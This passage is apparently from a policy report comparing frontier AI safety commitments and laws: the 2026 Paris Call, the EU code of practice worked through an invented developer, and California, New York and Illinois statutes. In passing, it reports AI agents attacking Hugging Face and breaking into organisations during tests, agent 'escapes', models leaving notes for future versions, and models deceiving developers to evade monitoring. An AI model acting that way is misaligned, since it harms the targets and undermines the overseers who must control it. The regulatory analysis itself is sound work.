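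Company safety measures again became the main subject of a high-level meeting on 9 November 2026. Macron invited about fifty leaders, executives and researchers to attend in Paris or by video. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The participants signed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

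The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is much closer to the Seoul commitments, which it cites, than to the New Delhi ones. Developers of frontier models promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support evaluations by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also agree to work on clear internal responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

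Some of the contents go further than what was agreed in Seoul. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Covering the period before release matters because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, before any release. Signatories also acknowledge the danger of abliteration, a technique that alters an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the parties plan to share information about serious incidents and publish less sensitive evaluation results in a common format.

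The Seoul text is stronger than the Paris Call on when a company should stop, because it includes thresholds. The Paris Call requires a company to be able to switch a model off, but not to say what would lead it to do so. A company could therefore install an excellent shutdown mechanism and never use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

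The signatories also make a tougher-sounding commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This mostly repeats an existing duty in countries that have a frontier AI law. Elsewhere there may be no standard to comply with, so the force of the commitment depends on what each government does at home.

Two published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which would explain the additions, but not why the Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list of ten companies and missing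 from the Dutch list of nine.

The wording also differs between versions. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list verification, transparency, incident reporting and risk management among the matters that need urgent results, but the Canadian version omits verification. Verification is the most important of the four for company promises, because the other three can all rely on what the company says about itself.

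Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the declaration, as did Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments, or how well they can work without the two leading AI powers. The declaration offers little reassurance to a company that worries about competitors with weaker safeguards, because several of the most important competitors have not signed it.

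### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: using AI to drive prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use.

Safety is therefore back among the stated priorities. But the wording concerns the use of AI, and the most important company measures come before anyone uses a model. Swiss officials have also linked the summit to fundamental rights and a rules-based international order, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*. This focus could equally lead to duties for developers or to another general declaration.

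Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will shape the programme as the Swiss government's delegate. Her experience running an organisation in which many countries share expensive research would be useful if governments wanted to develop evaluations together. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution, since companies might be both sponsors of the summit and the subject of its negotiations.

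The plans that the Swiss government published in August 2026 include no work on company commitments, such as a review of the Seoul promises or a second attempt to agree on shared thresholds. However, the organisers have left room in the programme for new developments and are inviting governments, companies, researchers and civil society to a series of consultations called "Road to Geneva". Any of them could still ask for the companies' frameworks to be on the agenda.

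## The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand a company's safety framework, test its models and fine it, powers that none of the summits gave officials. The Act sets out frontier developers' duties briefly and in general terms, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, that describes one way to meet them. A company that signs the code writes a safety framework, follows it, and uses it as evidence that it complies with the Act.

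### Models with systemic risk

The duties in Article 55 of the Act apply only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from capabilities at or above the level of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model qualifies if it has such capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has these capabilities. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a company can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can amend the criteria as technology develops.

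This compute threshold is a tenth of South Korea's. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, estimates that 5 to 15 companies worldwide are above it. A fixed threshold gives companies less discretion than the Seoul commitments, which let OpenAI decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. A company making a similar case for a model above the EU's threshold has to persuade the Commission.

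Article 55 imposes four duties on companies. According to RGPD's *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use; and document and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

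The Act does not say which tests a company should run or how much risk is acceptable. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) supplies much of this detail in ten commitments. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A European harmonised standard would give companies more protection, because under *Article 55* companies that meet one are legally presumed to comply.

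### Alder-4 before release

Suppose Alder, the invented company from the first section, has signed the code. On 1 March it notifies the Commission that Alder-4 will exceed the compute threshold, and it plans to release the model on 1 June. The code requires Alder to approve its framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, so the deadline is 29 March. Within five business days of approving it, Alder must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

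The code determines which subjects the framework covers, and Alder supplies the content. Alder has to define risk tiers and the safeguards for each tier. It must also specify who in the company is responsible for which risk, at what points in training it will run quick tests, and whether governments have any influence on the decision to go ahead. Finally, it has to estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached.

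Alder then identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Alder can therefore no longer leave biological weapons out of its framework. It also has to look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, but it decides which of these are systemic. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

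To analyse the risks, Alder collects outside information, tests the model, and works out how a dangerous capability could lead to harm. It chooses the tests, but the code sets standards for them. The testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous help from the model as the criminals in Alder's scenario. They must also have enough time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, so the three weeks that Alder originally gave its outside specialists would probably be too short.

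Besides testing the model, Alder must estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. This goes further than most existing frameworks. But Alder may call the risk "moderate" instead of giving a number, which would make it hard to show later that the estimate was wrong.

Next, Alder decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Alder might set the first tier at three networks and the second at seven, so Alder-4 has reached the first. The code does not supply these numbers, but it requires Alder to explain why they keep the risk acceptable and to add a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. If the risk is too high, Alder may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. This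 rule is close to the promise companies made in Seoul, but the code also covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model already on the market.

Alder can largely choose its own safeguards against misuse, provided they withstand attempts to get around them. The code gives examples, such as filtering answers and limiting access to vetted customers, but none is compulsory.

The rules on security are stricter. Alder must at least be able to keep out a group of about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It must also protect the model against insiders, including the model itself and spies who have joined the company. This appears broader than the standard that Anthropic narrowed in May 2025. The code lists specific measures, such as encrypting the weights and keeping a register of every copy, but Alder may replace most of them with others that serve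 the same purpose.

Independent outsiders must also test Alder-4. Alder chooses them and has to justify its choice, and they may not depend on the company financially. Alder can skip outside tests only if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified testers and found none. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

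By 1 June, Alder has to send the AI Office a Model Report. In it, Alder justifies its decision to release the model, describes the conditions that would invalidate that justification, and gives the test results along with any available reports from outsiders. The report also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check whether Alder interpreted the results fairly.

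If Alder is acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the model's release and would have narrowly missed even this extended deadline. However, the deadline applies to the report sent to the AI Office. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

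Alder does not need the AI Office to approve the report before it releases the model, so the code does not amount to a licensing system. The Commission can still intervene later if it finds the report unconvincing.

### After release

Alder must continue to monitor the model and give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers for publishing damaging findings if they follow its disclosure rules. It normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

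On 1 September, Alder learns that a criminal group used Alder-4 to break into a water utility and stop its pumps for a day. The deadline for reporting the incident depends on the harm:

| Harm involving the model | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
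| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

The utility is critical infrastructure, but a one-day stoppage is probably not irreversible. In that case, Alder would have until 6 September to report a cybersecurity breach. If the case is still open, it must provide an update by 4 October. If Alder resolves the case on 20 October, the final report is due by 19 December and must explain the root cause, including which safeguards failed. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

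The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore report an incident months after it happens without missing the deadline, although it may have broken its duty to monitor them.

The attack also gives Alder reason to update its Model Report and reassess its framework. Without an incident, Alder would assess the framework every 12 months and normally update the report on its most capable model every six months. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate and whether Alder has complied with it, but Alder carries it out itself. If Alder changes the framework, it must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

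Alder could use such an update to raise its first tier from three networks to five. The code does not forbid this or require advance permission. But Alder would have to justify the change to a regulator that has already seen the old number.

### Who signed and who refused

Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported the first signatures in the summer of 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Companies may withdraw at any time, which might explain why the list is now shorter.

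xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign. According to Newswav, the company thinks the code will hold back innovation and that Europe is on "the wrong path". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed as signatories either. Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, nine have signed at least the safety chapter. One of them, Mistral, had not published a safety framework under those commitments. It may have given one to the AI Office, since the code does not always require publication.

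A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code says that a non-signatory must show compliance through "other adequate means", report its measures to the AI Office, and explain why they are sufficient. One way to do this is a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the code. Meta, which rejected the code, may therefore still use it as a benchmark. Meta can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how the company works.

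Signatories, in contrast, can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that they are also expected to face smaller fines. These advantages are attractive enough that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation overstates the pressure, since Meta refused to sign and still sells its products in Europe, but the choice does have consequences.

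### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The most serious objection to the safety chapter is that companies still choose their own thresholds. Alder could set its first tier at three networks and its competitor Birch could set its own at five, and both could claim to follow the code. Birch would then release some models without safeguards that Alder considers necessary, and Alder would have a reason to relax its own rule.

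The code acknowledges that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", which is a reason not to set a single number. Instead, it lets companies choose their own tiers, provided the tiers are measurable and the company justifies them in a framework that it approves before release. Companies must also interpret the code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A threshold that no model could reach might satisfy the Seoul commitments, but it would be difficult to defend under this rule.

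The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. This could matter a great deal for weaker companies, since SaferAI's scores had already shown that most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. If the AI Office took the requirement seriously, it could ask each company why it had not adopted a better method that a competitor already used.

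This reply answers part of the objection. Companies still propose the threshold, but a regulator can now question it and, if necessary, test the model. However, the AI Office has no agreed level of acceptable risk to compare the company's proposal with. The Commission has not yet publicly rejected any company's threshold, so it is unclear how effective the duty to justify one is.

### The burden on developers

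Meta objects that the code does too much. The safety chapter does require considerable work. A signatory must prepare long reports, find outside testers, fund its own evaluation teams and keep documents for at least ten years after release. Some of this effort might otherwise go into research, including safety research.

The European Commission replies that companies that sign the code gain predictability and have less administrative work than if they had to prove compliance in some other way. This comparison assumes that the duties in Article 55 already exist, so it answers complaints about the code better than complaints about the Act, such as the objection that Europe should not regulate these models at all.

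A stronger reply is that the code's safety chapter applies to only a few companies, and the smaller ones may submit less detailed reports. A company can skip some of the work for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, and it does not have to repeat assessments that are still valid. Companies may also use cheaper methods if they can show that these work at least as well.

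Some of the requirements also resemble what companies had already promised or begun to do. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the code will shift companies towards safer practices by turning the Act's general duties into concrete standards. The added cost should be smallest for companies that already keep their promises. The code may help them compete, because rivals that sell in Europe must meet the same legal duties.

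### The Commission's powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

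Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum is therefore 3%, or about eleven days' revenue. This is far more than South Korea's maximum fine, but a company might accept it if releasing a model early gave it a lasting lead. Losing access to the European market would probably be a greater deterrent. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and also thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

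The AI Office has sources of information beyond companies' own reports. Engineers and other insiders can contact it anonymously through a secure inbox. Companies that build products on someone else's model can file a complaint if they suspect the model's developer has broken the rules. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover the duties for general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the enforcers, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate has become lead scientific adviser.

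### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, describes the earlier supervision as "very cooperative" and says the office asked companies with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55.

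Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Companies risk a fine for incorrect or misleading answers, so the requests carry more weight than the OECD's voluntary questionnaire.

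The summer's incidents soon became the main test of the new powers. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, and Anthropic's had broken into three organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

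On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, the deadlines in the code are of limited use until monitoring improves, because they start only when a company learns of an incident.

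The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

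A case against them would face a legal difficulty, because the attacks happened during tests. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a company places them on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over testing. But Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

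The code is clearer on this point. Signatories agree to manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to use isolated test environments or an equally effective alternative. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. But the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, a company could break its promises under the code during a test without facing a fine.

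## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, but a developer that doesn't follow its framework violates the law and can be fined. Under the EU's code of practice, a company that breaks a promise in its framework can still argue that it broke no law. New York and Illinois have passed laws since SB 53 that copy much of its wording and add to it.

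### Who must comply with SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is ten times the EU's and equal to South Korea's. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model may pass the threshold well after its first training run. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

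Only large developers need a safety framework. A start-up that has raised billions but sold little could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without writing a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the law sets fines only for large developers. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, starting by 1 January 2027.

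The duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
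- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out some obvious dangers. Alder, the invented company, worries that criminals will use its model to break into a water utility. If they direct the model closely, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because humans supervised it, however many people it hurt. The EU code requires companies to consider large-scale cyberattacks whether or not humans direct them.

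### The framework and the duty to follow it

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. national and international standards and industry best practice
2. thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
3. safeguards, based on the results of assessments
4. review of those assessments and safeguards before release or extensive internal use
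5. the use of outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
6. updates to the framework
7. security of unreleased model weights
8. the response to critical safety incidents
9. internal governance
10. risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get around oversight

The developer decides what to write under each heading. Before the bill passed, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The framework is binding because the developer must "comply with" the text it publishes. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can make material changes without anyone's approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

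Developers must also publish a transparency report no later than the day they release a new or substantially modified model. In the report, large developers must summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The deadline would have settled much of the dispute over Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Google would have had difficulty claiming that exception for a model available to hundreds of millions of users. Companies may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

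A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models that only staff can use. It sends them every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public does not see these summaries.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban applies to blog posts and interviews as well as formal documents.

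### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

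OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently without injuring anyone. Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the models had deceived the company, not if they had simply found a hole in its controls. The EU code is broader here because it also covers serious cybersecurity breaches that injure nobody.

SB 53 does not create an inspectorate, so insiders are probably the best source of evidence that a company has ignored its framework. The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a substantial danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to directors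 and officers every quarter. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The smallest company that counts as a large developer takes in that much revenue in less than 18 hours, while the EU's maximum fine equals about eleven days' revenue. The California Legislature did not define what counts as one violation, so a court could raise the total by counting every day or every model separately. The section on penalties gives the state no power to stop a release.

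### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), uses the same definitions and ten subjects as California's law. But it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while California's law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. The act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

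The main institutional difference is a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to implement the act and require further reporting, such as by having developers send it their frameworks. It must also agree to any alternative schedule for reports on internal use, whereas developers in California can set that schedule themselves.

Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office and paying a share of the office's costs. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

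Illinois's Senate Bill 315 passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law combines whistleblower protections like California's with a 72-hour deadline and disclosure statements like New York's. Unlike the other two laws, it also requires annual independent audits.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
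|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Models above 10²⁶ operations; framework only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| **Main duty** | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year |
| **Checker** | Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Independent auditor; state emergency management agency; Attorney General |
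| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| **Starting date** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states and everywhere else. This is plausible, since a company gains little from keeping three frameworks when one that satisfies New York should satisfy the other two. Congress could still override the laws, although *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one bill's sponsor is considering a version that would displace only weaker state laws.

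### Auditors in Illinois and California

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Until now, outsiders have relied on a company's own statements, leaks and visible failures to tell whether it followed its framework.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's auditor to have access to technical experts in frontier model safety and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result.

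Auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require them to read documents on its premises and may restrict what they copy or write down. Homewood and colleagues had recommended similar precautions.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
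- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority
- the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive the redacted copy. A developer that hires no auditor faces the same fines as one that ignores its framework.

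These are compliance audits, so the auditor does not have to judge whether Alder's tests are good enough. The review of internal controls is slightly broader, because an auditor could report that Alder's safety team lacks the authority to delay a release. But the developer chooses its auditor, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. An accreditation system for auditors might reduce this incentive, but Illinois does not have one.

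California took up that problem in September 2026 but did not make audits compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the same day, according to CIO Dive. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Senate Bill 813 deals with "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models and systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) dates the bill to 9 September.

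A press release from the California State Senate calls SB 813 a voluntary framework and says it takes effect on 1 January. The Government Operations Agency will set requirements for these organisations, including appropriate expertise. An earlier draft was more ambitious. As the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, a new state commission would have written minimum standards based on California law and "advanced" standards based on emerging best practice.

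Sources differ on what the organisations will assess. CIO Dive mentions compliance with state law, while *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* refers to the risks of AI systems and models. Assessing risks would be closer to an adequacy review, which none of the three main laws requires. The two bills may matter most in Illinois, where developers will need credible auditors from 2028 and could choose ones that California has registered.

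### Removing a promise to pause

Suppose Alder's framework has a threshold for help with biological weapons and promises to pause development of any model that crosses it until the safeguards work. On 1 March 2028, when all three laws apply in full, Alder deletes this promise and says instead that it will "weigh the risks and benefits".

None of the laws defines a material change, but this is almost certainly one. Alder therefore has until 31 March to publish the new framework and a justification, which can be short. "Our competitor Birch has not paused" might be enough if it is true. If Alder knows that Birch has paused, that justification could violate the ban on misleading statements.

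Alder's removal of the pause is lawful in California. SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to safeguards, but that approach does not have to include a pause. The Attorney General could sue over a late or false justification for the removal, but not over a weak one.

It is probably lawful in New York as well, but "weigh the risks and benefits" may be too brief to describe "in detail" how Alder handles safeguards. The Attorney General could argue that the framework no longer meets the act's requirements. Alder would then have to explain who weighs the risks and what evidence they use, but it could do so without restoring the promise.

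Illinois also allows the change, but Alder's next auditor would check whether the company published the new text on time and kept the old promise until 1 March. The auditor would not have to judge whether dropping the promise was wise.

But if a model had already crossed the threshold on 20 February and Alder had kept training it, Alder would have broken its framework for ten days, and deleting the promise afterwards would not undo that. If this were Alder's first violation in each state, and each state counted it once, the fines could reach $3 million in total.

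Alder might also release the model on 2 March, before the public has seen the new framework, which the 30-day period seems to allow. But Alder would have to publish a transparency report on the day of release that includes the steps it took to follow its framework. It could hardly write that report honestly without revealing the change.

Only California's rules applied when Anthropic replaced its pledge in February 2026. Even with all three laws in force, outsiders have no right to object before such a change takes effect.

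### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 led to the first prominent complaint under SB 53. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as High for cybersecurity, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, the group that tracks companies' pledges, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

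The complaint concerned safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI said it needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods. According to Fortune, the company admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI complied if its framework had always meant what the company says. But if the safety report narrowed the framework's promise, that looks like a material change, and SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification. If companies are allowed to resolve ambiguities in their frameworks on release day, they can choose the interpretation that permits the release.

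OpenAI could also argue that it misread its own framework in good faith, but the good-faith exemption covers misleading statements and does not mention failures to comply with the framework. A court might still be reluctant to fine a company for choosing a reasonable reading of an unclear sentence. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and the Midas Project cannot bring the case itself.

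The Hugging Face attack in July caused a similar dispute. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's criteria for Critical cybersecurity capabilities. At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to have specific safeguards in place before development continues. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would have made the final decision on whether a model had crossed the threshold, but California's Attorney General can now ask a court to decide.

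A group of states also demanded documents from OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August. They asked about the safety of its evaluations, any complaints or recommendations about additional safeguards (such as more human monitoring), and models that had apparently left notes for future versions of themselves. Such records could show whether staff had warned managers before the attack, which no published framework would reveal. The letter requests evidence but does not establish that OpenAI broke any law.

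### Do these laws reward vague promises?

A lawyer might advise Alder to replace "three of ten networks" with "a range of evidence about cyber capabilities", because breaking the first promise could lead to a fine and the second would be almost impossible to break. Laws that punish only broken promises give companies a reason to promise less and expose the most careful company to the greatest legal risk.

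The frameworks published since January 2026 give this objection some support. Anthropic made its pause pledge conditional, but the same framework added Risk Reports and outside audits, both of which outsiders can check fairly easily. Anthropic loosened some promises and made others more precise, which a company concerned only with avoiding fines would probably not have done.

OpenAI's changes fit the objection better in one respect, because it published many of the strict rules it adopted after the July incident as guidelines and blog posts, outside the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at the time, so it may not have done this to avoid liability. The rules may also create liability where they are, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and a court might decide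 that the guidelines qualify. OpenAI would also break the law if it misled the public about following them.

Companies also made vague promises before these laws. xAI removed its specific thresholds in August 2025, a month before California's governor signed SB 53, and SaferAI found weak frameworks across the industry before the law took effect. Fines of $1 million are also too small to explain much of what these companies do. Companies would have a stronger incentive to be vague if legislators raised the fines without setting minimum standards for the frameworks' content.

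The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), one of two bills that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would require annual checks by outside verifiers, who would report where a developer's safety framework needs "additional clarity and detail". From 2029, developers could hire only verifiers that the state had accredited. The checks would expose vague promises but would not force companies to improve them.

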